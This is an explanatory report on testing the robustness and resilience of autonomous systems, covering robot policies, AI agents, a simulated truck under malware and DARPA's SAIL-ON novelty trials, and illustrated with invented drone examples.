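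In one of their network examples, the limit can depend on whether load is rising or falling. The example is slotted ALOHA, in which users share a channel by sending packets in equal time slots and later resend any that collide. Retries cause more collisions, so the backlog can jump suddenly, and the system shows hysteresis, meaning that its behaviour depends on its recent state. Such a system may fail at one load as traffic grows and recover only at a much lower one. Testers who suspect hysteresis should measure the limit twice, once as the condition worsens and once as it eases.

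### A scale from fragile to antifragile

Some systems improve under stress, and the writer Nassim Taleb calls them antifragile. In *Antifragility Analysis and Measurement Framework for Systems of Systems*, Johnson and Gheorghe (2013) tried to measure antifragility by scoring a system on ten criteria and averaging the scores. The criteria include redundancy, how tightly the system's parts depend on one another, and whether it learns from mistakes. An average from −10 to just below −3 means the system is fragile, −3 to 3 means it is robust, or unchanged by stress, and anything above 3 means it is antifragile.

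In their worked example, the US electricity grid in a severe solar storm has an average score of −4.3, which is fragile. Scores on individual criteria range from −8, for both growing disorder and lack of practice under stress, to +4 for learning from mistakes. The scores represent a hypothetical survey of experts, so they illustrate the method and are not findings about the grid. The average also mixes timescales. Learning from mistakes might help before the next storm but won't keep the power on during this one, and without that criterion the average would be −5.2.

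A tester who has measured performance can get the useful part of the scale from the curve of performance against stress. The system is fragile to that stress where the curve falls, unaffected where it is flat, and benefits where it rises. Johnson and Gheorghe include such a curve in their simulation, where performance improves with stress up to a tipping point and then collapses. Neither drone finds more walkers as the wind rises, so the upper part of the scale, for systems that benefit from stress, would stay empty. Expert scoring may still be useful for systems like a national grid, which nobody can test past its limit.

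### Scoring a model on altered inputs

Researchers in machine learning measure much the same thing under other names. They score a model on a standard set of tasks, alter the inputs in ways that shouldn't stop a competent system, and score it again. The alteration, or perturbation, plays the part of the mission condition. A common summary is the ratio

R = min(altered score ÷ original score, 1)

where the cap at 1 prevents a lucky altered score from counting as better than perfect. Taking still air as the original condition and a 12-metre wind as the altered one, Design A has a ratio of 0.37 and Design B has 0.84.

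Because the ratio compares only the original and altered conditions, it gives the total loss between them, but a tester can't use it to locate the limit or tell a sudden fall from a steady one. That requires testing several strengths of the same alteration, measured on a physically meaningful scale.

### Robot policies under changed cameras, light and starting positions

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements, in this case from camera images and a written instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies in simulation. They started from 40 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket, and generated 14,000 variants. Each variant changed one of seven things: the camera, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the sharpness of the image.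 Some variants moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, and some tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the policies completed.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting position | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
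| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Four of these policies score within three percentage points of one another on the original tasks. With a changed camera they range from 4.3% to 59.7%, so scores on the standard benchmark were almost no help in predicting which would fail. One cause may be the lack of a wrist camera, which would keep its close view of the object when the room camera moves. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera loses far more than the version with one.

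For the final benchmark of 10,030 tasks, Fei and colleagues removed variants that most models had solved and sorted the rest into five levels of difficulty by how many of four reference models succeeded on each. Level 1 holds the tasks that all four solved, and Level 5 holds those that none did. The average success of those four models must therefore fall from 100% to zero across the levels, regardless of how brittle the robots are. The slope of this decline does not measure brittleness, because the same results determine both the difficulty levels and the success rates.

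The second detail is that OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when the researchers reworded its instructions, largely because it was ignoring them. When they deleted the instructions altogether, the policy did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Asked for a different object, it usually still fetched the original one, and its success rate fell almost to zero. A flat curve can mean that a system handles a condition well or that it ignores it, and testers can tell which by adding trials in which the correct action changes.

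They also retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, layouts, wording and image noise. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting position, which the training examples did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by 5 degrees, so the camera gain mostly shows that engineers can extend a limit they already know about.

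Results from 2026 suggest that robustness has improved unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that completes 98.2% of the original tasks and 96.2% with a changed starting position, a condition under which most of the 2025 policies failed. It completes only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than two percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changes, but its success rate falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. These results all come from simulation, and a real arm could have other weaknesses.

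### AI agents under reworded tasks and failing tools

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search or a booking database. Its operating conditions vary because people phrase requests differently and tools time out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant questions that require browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. For each task, they generated five rewordings with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, they injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, or changed date formats and data field names. They then calculated a capped ratio for each kind of change. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, repeats these three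 ratios.

Most models scored close to 1 under tool faults and format changes. Scores varied much more under rewording, where some models still lost a good deal of accuracy and the latest models generally did modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than changes in wording.

This may be partly because the faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. A fault would survive all three retries with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. This is uncertain, because the paper's prose describes the agent as doing the retrying. Either way, scores near the ceiling are little help in locating the limit. To find it, testers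 would have to raise the fault rate until accuracy crossed the threshold, just as the rescue service raised the wind speed until both drones failed.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) comes closer to drawing a curve. It varies the strength of rewording, ε, and the intensity of tool faults, λ, and defines a "degradation gradient" and a "critical threshold", which correspond to slope and limit. The experiment used only 20 tasks and two models that were already dated, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Agents using Gemini completed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with ε at 0.2, which added distracting details and mid-task corrections. There were 160 runs at each level, so the difference is 14 runs. Because the runs repeat the same 20 tasks, the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 160 independent runs.

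Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered the performance of a simple agent design by 7.5 points and that of a design that reflects on its own failures by 10 points. Gupta gives the slopes as 0.38 and 0.50 for each 0.1 of λ, but that would mean falls of 76 and 100 points over the range he tested, so the figures must be per whole unit of λ. This mistake is easy to make with a scale that has no physical meaning, and a reader who accepted the printed unit would think the agents ten times as brittle as they were.

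### Objections to the measures

Slopes in different units cannot be compared directly. If Design A's steepest fall in mist is 0.10 for every 100 metres of lost visibility (an invented figure), we cannot tell whether that is worse than 0.183 per metre per second of wind. One workable remedy is to multiply each slope by the amount the condition can change during one search. If the wind can gain 2 metres per second in 30 minutes and visibility can drop by 300 metres, the possible losses are 0.37 and 0.30, so wind is the greater danger. In a valley where visibility can drop by 500 metres, the loss in mist would be 0.50, and mist would be the greater danger. How much each condition can change is a judgement about the place, so the report should also include the raw slopes.

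Many alterations have no unit. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy completes 94.9% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed lighting and 60.8% with a changed starting position, but warns that the categories differ in difficulty. The lighting changes may have been milder. It is safer to compare systems facing the same alteration. To compare alterations with each other, testers need an outside reference, such as how often each occurs in use or how well a human operator copes with it.

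A single score also hides which condition causes performance to fall. The policy in *RoboSeed* scores 80.0% over all 10,030 variants, but this does not show how well it handles changes in lighting or starting position. The score weights each condition by its number of variants in the benchmark, which was not chosen to match a robot's expected work. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall robustness as the unweighted average of three ratios, so an agent with perfect ratios for faults and formats but 0.70 for rewording gets 0.90. Publishing a separate score for each condition avoids this problem, with the lowest as the headline figure if one is needed.

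Even a profile can be too coarse. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of agent tests, separates random connection faults from faults of meaning, such as a to-do list that conflicts with the calendar although each is consistent on its own. Its robustness score covers only the connection faults. On one task with an ambiguous recipient, nine of 14 models scored zero in all three trials because they messaged one of three possible people without asking. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu and Pedersen (2026) argue that measures of an agent's uncertainty can show that something has gone wrong without identifying the type of fault. They examine each tool's response as it reaches the agent and conclude that a reliable diagnosis requires combining several signals.

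A profile of single conditions also does not show how conditions interact. Fei and colleagues measure interactions with a gap calculated from four success rates: with neither change, with each alone, and with both. They divide each rate by the sum of the four to get its share. For each change, they then add the shares of the two cases that include it. The gap is the share for both changes minus the product of these two totals. For Design A, with wind and loss of GPS as the changes, the rates are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, which sum to 3.05. The gap is 0.30 ÷ 3.05 − (1.20 ÷ 3.05)², or −0.056. It would be zero if the two effects multiplied, which would give Design A a success rate of about 0.85 under both changes. In 2,000 trials of each pair of changes with OpenVLA-OFT, the gaps were consistently negative, so that policy also did worse under combined changes than its results under separate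 changes would predict.

The last objection is that a uniformly poor system scores as not brittle. An invented Design C that finds 30% of walkers in every wind has a steepest fall of zero, a hardness-to-ductility ratio of 1 and a perfect capped ratio. The same thing happens less obviously with real systems. When the layout of objects changes, π0-fast loses 15.2 points and OpenVLA-OFT loses 20.0, so π0-fast looks sturdier. It also has the better capped ratio, 0.82 against 0.79. But π0-fast had less to lose because it started lower, and it completes 70.3% of the altered tasks while OpenVLA-OFT completes 77.1%.

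Testers can deal with this by applying the acceptance threshold before they calculate any slope. Design C never reaches 0.70, so its envelope is empty and it has no limit from which to measure a fall. For systems that pass in ordinary conditions, testers should report the altered score with the loss, so that a buyer can see both how far performance fell and where it ended up.

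## Measuring loss and recovery after a disruption

If a drone loses its GPS signal during a search, the crew can't tell from the drone's limit and slope how much searching it will miss or whether it will return to normal. To measure this part of resilience, called rebound, testers cause a disruption at a known moment and record what the system does from then on.

### The procedure

Testers first need a quantity they can record throughout the mission. P(c) is unsuitable because each search gives only one result, at the end. For the invented drone, they could use the search rate, which is the area it photographs properly per minute divided by the area it photographs per minute in an undisturbed search. A value of 1 is normal, and 0 means searching has stopped. Engineers call such a quantity the system's function, written F(t).

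The measured quantity should matter to the mission. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) describes a military simulation in which a cyberattack halved system performance without significantly affecting the mission measures, including the number of flights flown.

Testers next record undisturbed runs, because the search rate varies even without a fault as the drone turns and climbs. They then inject a fault, meaning they cause one deliberately. For example, ten minutes into a search, a program could start feeding false positions to Design A's flight computer. Beling, McDermott and colleagues (2021) point out in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems* that many standard tests change only the system's surroundings, while resilience tests require testers to change the system's internal state. This is easier if the makers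 have built in a way to do it. Testers keep recording until function settles or the mission ends.

Testers repeat the disruption with different timings and severities. Losing GPS for 20 seconds on a straight pass may have no effect, while the same loss during a turn above a ridge may put the drone on the wrong strip. Testers also need an undisturbed run in the same conditions to compare with each disrupted run.

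Repetition is the main advantage over a red-team exercise, in which skilled people attack a working system. Ligo and colleagues note that such exercises usually happen only once, so they don't support statistical conclusions, and that testers on live systems generally have to limit their attacks to protect critical functions.

### What to read from the curve

Four quantities describe the fall and the return.

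- The depth of the fall is 1 minus the lowest value of F(t).
- The time to recover runs from the injection until function returns to an agreed level and stays there.
- The level regained is the value at which function settles.
- The lost area is the area between normal function and the recorded curve, ∫(1 − F(t)) dt.

For the drone, the lost area is the amount of searching lost to the disruption, measured in minutes of normal searching. Dividing it by the length of the mission and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score equal to the share of normal output that the system kept. The lost-area idea comes from 2003 work on earthquakes by Bruneau and colleagues.

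The table applies these measures to three invented disruptions, each ten minutes into a 30-minute search.

| Invented disruption | Lowest function | Time to recover | Level regained | Normal minutes lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fall, steady recovery | 0.4 | 6 min | 1.0 | ½ × 0.6 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.94 |
| Shallow fall, sudden recovery | 0.7 | 6 min | 1.0 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.94 |
| Shallow fall, no recovery | 0.7 | None | 0.7 | 0.3 × 20 = 6.0 | 0.80 |

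The first two disruptions have the same score, although one drop is twice as deep as the other. This may not matter much for search rate, since the drone searches the same area either way. It would matter a great deal for height above the ground, because a brief, deep drop could make the drone hit a tree.

A crew can compare the lost minutes with the time they have to spare. Suppose Design A normally covers the square kilometre in 27 minutes. It can lose 1.8 minutes and still finish, but if it loses 6 minutes, a ninth of the hillside goes unsearched.

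The score also depends on when the fault occurs. If the third disruption happens at minute 27 instead of minute 10, the drone loses only 0.9 normal minutes and scores 0.97, better than the drone that recovered fully. Testers should therefore inject faults at the same times when comparing designs.

The period over which they calculate the score matters just as much. If they count only the minutes from the fall until the drone recovers or the search ends, all three disruptions score 0.70, even though one drone never recovered.

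### A truck under malware attack

In *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023), Weisman, Kott and colleagues tried the lost-area method on a partly simulated truck. They used real electronic control units, the small computers that run parts of a vehicle, from a security test kit made by Toyota. A game engine simulated the rest of the truck, its driver and the terrain. Software from a US Army laboratory passed messages between the control units and the game engine, and injected the cyberattacks.

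This arrangement costs less than attacking real trucks and, unlike a set of control units on a bench, shows how an attack affects speed and fuel use. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes the test environment, which is meant only to reasonably approximate a generic military vehicle, so the results are better evidence about the method than about any actual truck.

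The researchers simulated malware in three of the truck's controllers. In the fan controller, it kept the cooling fan running, which drained engine power. In the suspension controller, it made the truck appear to be tilting, so the truck went into a "limp home" mode with fewer gears. In the main engine controller, it made the engine behave erratically.

The truck's defensive software could respond to an attack by reloading a controller's firmware, which temporarily disabled that controller. A truck can't run without its engine controller, so a backup took over during the reload. Weisman and colleagues made the backup different from the original so that one attack would be less likely to disable both, even though this reduced engine performance.

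The experiments excluded help from people at a remote centre because mountains or the malware itself might block the radio. They therefore measure only the truck's own ability to recover.

The experiment combined three trucks, five terrains, four cargo weights, and three attacks plus an undisturbed baseline. Each combination had 30 runs, for a total of 7,200, and each run typically lasted 15 minutes. Every attacked run had a matching undisturbed run in which the simulated driver's attention drifted in exactly the same way. The experiment's resilience measure, R, is the area under the attacked run's curve divided by the area under the matching run's curve. R equals the drone's score when normal function is constant, and it also works when hills make normal function rise and fall.

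The effect of cargo weight on the medium truck's resilience depended on the attack. Under the suspension attack, R for fuel efficiency stayed high on a flat road but was lower in hills. Heavier cargo reduced R further in hills and on a steady climb, and made no difference on the other terrains. Under the fan attack, R was generally lower with lighter loads, because a stuck fan takes a larger share of the engine's power when the truck is light and the terrain is easy.

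Weisman and colleagues conclude that the results support R as a valid measure, mainly because R changed as they expected. That is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show that a truck with a high R is more likely to deliver its cargo.

The meaning of the results depends on the period measured and the function chosen. The formula for R covers the whole run, but the description of the calculation covers only the period of the attack, and the drone example shows how much that difference can matter. The area under a speed curve is distance, so a loss there is distance not travelled, but the area under a curve of kilometres per litre has no similarly clear meaning.

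The third detail is smoothing. The researchers replaced each reading with the median over 72 seconds to remove the fan's normal on-off cycle, then averaged the 30 runs. A running median of that length erases any isolated dip shorter than about 36 seconds. Averaging can also make sudden recoveries at different times look like one gradual recovery. Testers who care about short outages should also examine the unsmoothed runs.

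### A model of the fall and the return

R gives the total loss but not whether the attack was weak or the defence strong. To separate these, Weisman and colleagues modelled function as a contest between malware and "bonware", their word for everything that helps the truck resist and recover, including its physical toughness. With normal function set to 1, the model is

dF/dt = B(1 − F) − MF

Malware removes a share M of the remaining function each second, and bonware restores a share B of the missing function. If both stay constant and function starts at 1, the solution is

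F(t) = B/(M + B) + [M/(M + B)] × e^(−(M + B)t)

Function falls towards B/(M + B) and stays there until the attack ends. In the example that the researchers plot, M is 0.0019 and B is 0.0222, so function should settle at 0.0222 ÷ 0.0241, or 0.92, which matches the recorded curve. (The plot's label and caption disagree about which truck, terrain and attack it shows.)

When the attack stops, M drops to zero and the gap closes at a rate set by B. With these values, half the missing function returns in 31 seconds. Function is within 2% of normal after about 62 seconds and within 0.1% after about 197. In the model, function never fully returns to normal, so a recovery time means little unless the tester also reports the level of function that counted as recovered.

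The two fitted quantities, M and B, separate information that R combines. Doubling both leaves the depth of the fall unchanged but makes the fall and the recovery twice as fast. To make the fall shallower, a developer has to raise B relative to M.

However, M and B both depend on more than the software. Under the same attack on the heavy truck's engine controller, both changed with cargo and terrain. B was at least ten times as large as M, which Weisman and colleagues attribute largely to the machinery's physical resilience. A buyer therefore can't use B to grade the defensive software without further runs with that software off.

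The model also assumes that function never becomes negative, so it excludes a system that an attacker has turned against its own mission. A companion paper, *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023), allows for random variation in when the malware and bonware are active.

### The stages of recovery in FOREST

A system may recover slowly, for example, because it detected the fault late, or because it detected the fault at once but then waited for an operator who didn't trust the fallback. The Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) divides recovery into elements that testers can observe separately. Researchers working with the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US university research centre, developed it for the Department of Defense. They focused mainly on cyberattacks, but SERC's *Developmental Test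 and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021) says the principal findings apply to operational resilience in general.

FOREST relies on two design features. A resilience mode is a separate way of operating that the system can switch to. A sentinel is a well-protected monitor that detects trouble and makes the switch. In an example from Beling and colleagues, a system compares two GPS units to detect tampering, then switches to inertial navigation, which tracks position from the vehicle's own motion. The table lists what a tester should observe under FOREST, using the invented example of a drone that receives false GPS positions and can navigate by camera instead.

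| Element | What the tester observes | Invented drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Speed and accuracy of detection | Seconds until the drone notices that its GPS units disagree |
| Isolation | Accuracy of automatic diagnosis, and whether more diagnosis is worth the delay | Whether it blames GPS and not the compass |
| Options | Number of resilience modes for each scenario | Camera navigation and manual control |
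| Evaluation | Whether each mode is available, and how usable and clear operators find it | Whether there is enough light for the camera, and whether the crew understand the display |
| Confidence | Self-tests, training, and consistency of operators' choices | Whether five crews switch modes at about the same time |
| Readiness | Whether the mission can survive and adapt in the new mode | Whether the drone can finish the search by camera |
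| Execution | Stability in the new mode, and the share of modes tested | Whether the drone holds its course during the switch |

(In 2022 the researchers counted eight elements but listed test considerations for only these seven. The eighth is probably retesting after an event and throughout the system's life, which SERC's *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience* (2023) mentions.)

FOREST includes the people whom the truck experiments left out. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems*, want testers to account for whether a system needs a defender's help to resist or recover. If the drone can't switch to camera navigation until someone presses a button, the recovery time will be shorter with an engineer waiting at the console than with a tired volunteer watching the hillside.

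Test teams choose their own measures for each element. One example from Beling and colleagues is the fraction of injected scenarios that the system sensed. If the drone detects 18 of 20 false GPS signals, the fraction is 0.90. Testers also need to count false alarms in undisturbed runs, because an alarm that is always on would score 1.

Weisman and colleagues class FOREST as a qualitative assessment by experts and point out that it doesn't prescribe the tests. The "qualitative" label is slightly unfair, since the framework includes measured quantities as well as operators' ratings. But Beling and Standard themselves say that the resulting requirements measure components, and that they inform an evaluation of resilience when testers combine them with other data.

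A later pilot on a defence programme came closer to measuring the outcome. In *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot*, Standard and Beling (2023) trace the chain of events from a disruption to a loss. For example, false GPS data might make a drone take a wrong turn (a hazardous action) and fly low over bystanders (a hazard state), which could end in a loss. In their scheme, testers inject the cause and record the recovery time, the number of hazardous actions and the time in hazard states, with and without the resilience mode, to show how much the mode contributes.

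The scheme's simulations draw recovery times from a distribution that the modeller sets. The results can therefore show how fast recovery needs to be, but a real system's recovery speed has to be measured in tests. The sentinel both detects and counts hazardous actions, so the total omits any that it fails to detect. An independent recording would solve this. There is still little published evidence for the framework, and the case study in McDermott, Clifford and colleagues (2022), *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II*, concerns a fictional system.

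### Why rankings change

Resilience has several senses, so measures of it can rank the same two systems differently without either ranking being wrong. *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) gives the example of a system A that recovers more slowly than system B from a disturbance of a given size, yet recovers from a larger disturbance that B could not recover from.

He also asks why anyone should prefer recovery to not being disturbed at all. Two computers operate in a place with strong electrical interference. One has heavy shielding and hardly ever falters, while the other fails often but always recovers. They deliver equally dependable service, although many people would call only the second resilient. Its ability to recover may help in situations where shielding doesn't, but a buyer would need to know how likely those situations are.

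Averaging recovery time over only the runs in which a drone lost function can make a sturdy drone look slower to recover than a fragile one. The sturdy drone keeps working through mild faults, so its average includes only the severe ones, while the fragile drone's average includes both. Runs with no loss of function belong in the results, with a depth of loss of zero.

The choice of disruptions can also reverse a ranking. Engineers often estimate a coverage factor, c, the probability that a system tolerates a disturbance when one occurs. (This is not the combinatorial coverage of a set of tests.) If disturbances are rare and occur f times a year, the system fails about (1 − c) × f times a year. Strigini argues that c depends on the type of disturbance, so a value measured in a laboratory, with frequent faults, may not correctly predict failures in the field, where faults are rare.

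In an invented example, drone Design A resumes its search after 95% of GPS losses but only 60% of camera faults, while Design B resumes after 80% of both. If three-quarters of the injected faults are GPS losses and the rest are camera faults, Design A has a coverage factor of 0.86 and Design B has 0.80. If those proportions are reversed, Design A's coverage factor drops to 0.69 and Design B's stays at 0.80, even though neither design has changed.

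Packing many faults into a short trial can also distort the result. Strigini notes that it changes how alert and tired people are. For example, a crew that normally meets two faults a year will start to expect them after six in one afternoon. Strigini also notes that the faster pace may cause slow recovery processes to fail when they would work well at a realistic pace.

Tests that inject faults may also be unfair to systems designed to prevent those faults. A drone whose controls make wrong commands almost impossible has little need to recover from them, but it will score worse on a test that injects them. Strigini sees some benefit in such tests, because the designers may be wrong about which faults can occur. Even so, no set of injected faults can represent disruptions that nobody listed.

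### Reporting the results

Weisman and colleagues accept that resilience depends on the goal, the attack and the conditions, and they recommend measuring it against a defined set of attacks and uses. In practice, this means publishing the list of disruptions and giving the separate quantities for each, as the table does for the two invented drones. The table assumes that Design B relies on a ground computer to work out which strips the drone has missed, so Design B can't return to them without a radio link.

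| Disruption at minute 10 (invented) | Design | Lowest function | Time to recover | Level regained | Normal minutes lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS lost | A | 0.4 | 6 min | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.94 |
| GPS lost | B | 0.8 | 12 min | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Radio link lost | A | 0.9 | 4 min | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Radio link lost | B | 0.7 | None | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.80 |

After losing GPS, Design A recovers in half the time, but Design B's performance drops less and it misses less of the search. After losing the radio link, Design A is better on every measure. Design A also has the higher average score, 0.97 compared with 0.88, which would be enough reason for a service in deep valleys that block radio to choose it. A service on open moorland, where the link never fails, might reasonably choose Design B.

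Each row should also give the severity of the disruption, the number of runs and how much their results varied. Runs that never recover need particular care because they have no recovery time to average. If 18 of 20 runs recover in about six minutes and the other two never do, reporting only the six-minute average leaves out the two failed searches.

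## Measuring the response to conditions nobody planned for

Testers can measure how a drone handles wind, fog or a lost GPS signal because someone anticipated those conditions. Graceful extensibility, the ability to extend capacity when a surprise challenges a system's limits, is harder to test. Once a test plan includes smoke, for example, the designers can model it, and the trial measures robustness to an expected condition instead.

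In an interview with the magazine Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods distinguishes rare events from model surprises. A rare event is one that people have thought of but consider unlikely. People often underestimate how frequent such events are, and Woods notes that Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. A model surprise is an event that doesn't fit the model at all, often because the world has changed since the model was built. For the invented rescue service, a wind of 15 metres per second is a rare event, while smoke from a heath fire is a model surprise because neither drone maker considered it.

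Strigini points out that engineers can predict how often a familiar hardware fault will occur and how much a spare part will help. They usually can't predict how often software faults will occur in very reliable systems, but they can still work out which designs would tolerate a given pattern of failure. Designers can only try to keep an open mind about events that fall outside their model, and they get no indication of how well they have succeeded.

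Flexible defences can also fail in unexpected ways. In the 1970s, engineers began running the same computation on several computers so that the working ones could outvote a faulty one. They believed three computers were enough to survive one failure, but discovered that a faulty computer could send each of the others a different message and stop the working majority from enforcing the right result. Surviving one failure might therefore take four computers.

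### The stress-strain model

Woods and Wreathall borrowed a plot from materials science to describe how organisations stretch. An engineer pulls on a metal bar and plots the force (stress) against the amount the bar stretches (strain). At first the stretch is proportional to the force, and the bar springs back when the engineer lets go. Under more force, the bar stretches further for each added unit of force and stays deformed after release. Finally, it yields quickly and breaks.

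In the organisational version, stress is the demand on the system, and strain is how far the system stretches to meet it. The curve begins with a uniform region, where the system meets rising demand with planned responses. Strigini's example is a hospital that handles more patients by lengthening working hours within its normal procedures. When those responses run out, the system enters the extra region, where people or machines reorganise to meet demand beyond the normal maximum, finding new resources or freeing them from other work. Each further increase in demand tends to be harder to meet, and gaps can appear in the work, until the system can find no more capacity and fails.

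The table gives an invented case for Design B, which normally finishes its search with two minutes to spare. Drifting smoke hides some strips of hillside on the first pass. The drone can refly a strip in one minute, using its ordinary routine for missed strips. Once it has used its two spare minutes, volunteers improvise by checking the remaining hidden strips with binoculars from a ridge. Each strip takes them three minutes, and they have 12 minutes available.

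| Strips hidden by smoke (invented) | Extra flying by the drone | Improvised work by people | Total stretch | Strips never searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min | 0 |
| 2 | 2 min | 0 min | 2 min | 0 |
| 4 | 2 min | 6 min | 8 min | 0 |
| 6 | 2 min | 12 min | 14 min | 0 |
| 8 | 2 min | 12 min | 14 min | 2 |

The uniform region ends at two hidden strips and the extra region at six, so improvisation adds four strips of capacity, each requiring three times the effort. Nobody had planned for smoke, but the drone's routine handled the first two strips because it responds to any missed strip, whatever the cause.

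Woods and Wreathall also stress calibration, a system's ability to recognise which region it is in. Design A's planner doesn't check for gaps, so it would report a complete search whether smoke had hidden two strips or eight. Even if the same volunteers were on the ridge, they wouldn't know where to look.

### What testers would have to record

To draw this plot for an autonomous system, testers need a measure of demand that doesn't depend on the system's own reports. In the smoke trial, a separate camera could count the hidden strips. Testers also need a measure of stretch, such as extra flying time, battery charge or human effort. For a software agent, the measure of stretch could be computing time, tool calls and requests for help.

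Testers should note when the system leaves its planned response and when it fails, then repeat some runs with improvisation forbidden. Those runs show where the planned response alone would have failed. Without them, testers can't tell whether the improvisation was needed. Strigini raises this problem for real crises, where nobody can check how events would have developed without the improvisation.

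Machine and human effort belong in separate columns, as in the table. Without volunteers, capacity would drop from six strips to two. The report also has to state whose help counted. In the Increment interview, Woods argues that no unit can have enough graceful extensibility alone. A hospital emergency department in a mass-casualty event needs staff and space from other departments, which have to be ready to provide them.

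Finally, testers should check the system's state afterwards. A metal bar can survive a load but stay bent, and a crew can finish a hard search too tired to start another. *Is toughness a better metaphor than resilience?* proposes "toughness" instead because it includes the plastic region, where a material absorbs a great deal of energy while deforming permanently.

Some researchers have tried to calculate a score from the curve. *Quantifying Cyber-Resilience Against Resource-Exhaustion Attacks* (2014) starts from the area under a material's stress-strain curve, which gives the energy absorbed per unit of volume, and tests the idea on a very simple network queueing problem. For Design B, the area is 2 strip-minutes in the uniform region and 48 in the extra region, for a total of 50. The four extra strips are easier to interpret than this total, because a strip-minute has no obvious meaning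 for a rescue service.

The plot also has two weaknesses that better data won't remove. It has only one axis for demand, although smoke and a failing radio create different kinds of demand. It also leaves out time, as Strigini observes. That omission is acceptable for a bar under slowly increasing force, but six strips hidden in the first ten minutes are easier to deal with than six hidden in the last two minutes. *Multidimensional approach to complex system resilience analysis* adds stress as a dimension to models of performance over time. For the drone, that would mean recording a recovery curve at each level of smoke.

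### Surprises held back by a separate team

Testers can choose an unexpected condition in advance, provided they keep it from the system and its designers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, built its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme around this idea. When it announced the programme in February 2019, DARPA named an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as conditions that AI systems handle badly (DARPA, 2019).

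In its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, DARPA objected to studies in which the researchers who build a system also invent the novelty used to test it. It defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. Separate teams would write software to generate such situations, and DARPA preferred unpredictable generators to ones that picked from a long prepared list.

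The programme ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall between six evaluation teams and ten teams that designed agents. Agents worked in several settings, including Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition, so that designers couldn't tailor them to one game. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three settings and a separate military one.

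The table lists the types with the programme's chess examples. The drone examples are invented.

| Type | Chess example | Drone example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | The walker is under a foil blanket |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A frightened child hides from the drone |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | The walker signals with a mirror |
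| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | The crew's base is behind a ridge |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player one too | Nesting birds attack the drone when it comes close |
| Environment | All pieces move forward a square every three turns | Smoke drifts over the hillside |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The search is for a group that has split up |
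| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A landslip changes the ground during the search |

Each trial began with ordinary instances of the task, such as normal games. The evaluators then introduced the novelty at a point unknown to the agent and left it in place. The baseline was a strong agent with no special means of handling novelty, which faced the same sequence. The evaluators repeated the trials many times and varied the point of change, so an agent couldn't do well by guessing when it would come.

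Some agents detected the change when their own predictions failed. One, HYDRA, compared its behaviour with its model's predictions, then looked for changes to the model that would explain any differences. This needs far less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which typically takes millions of attempts.

### How SAIL-ON scored its agents

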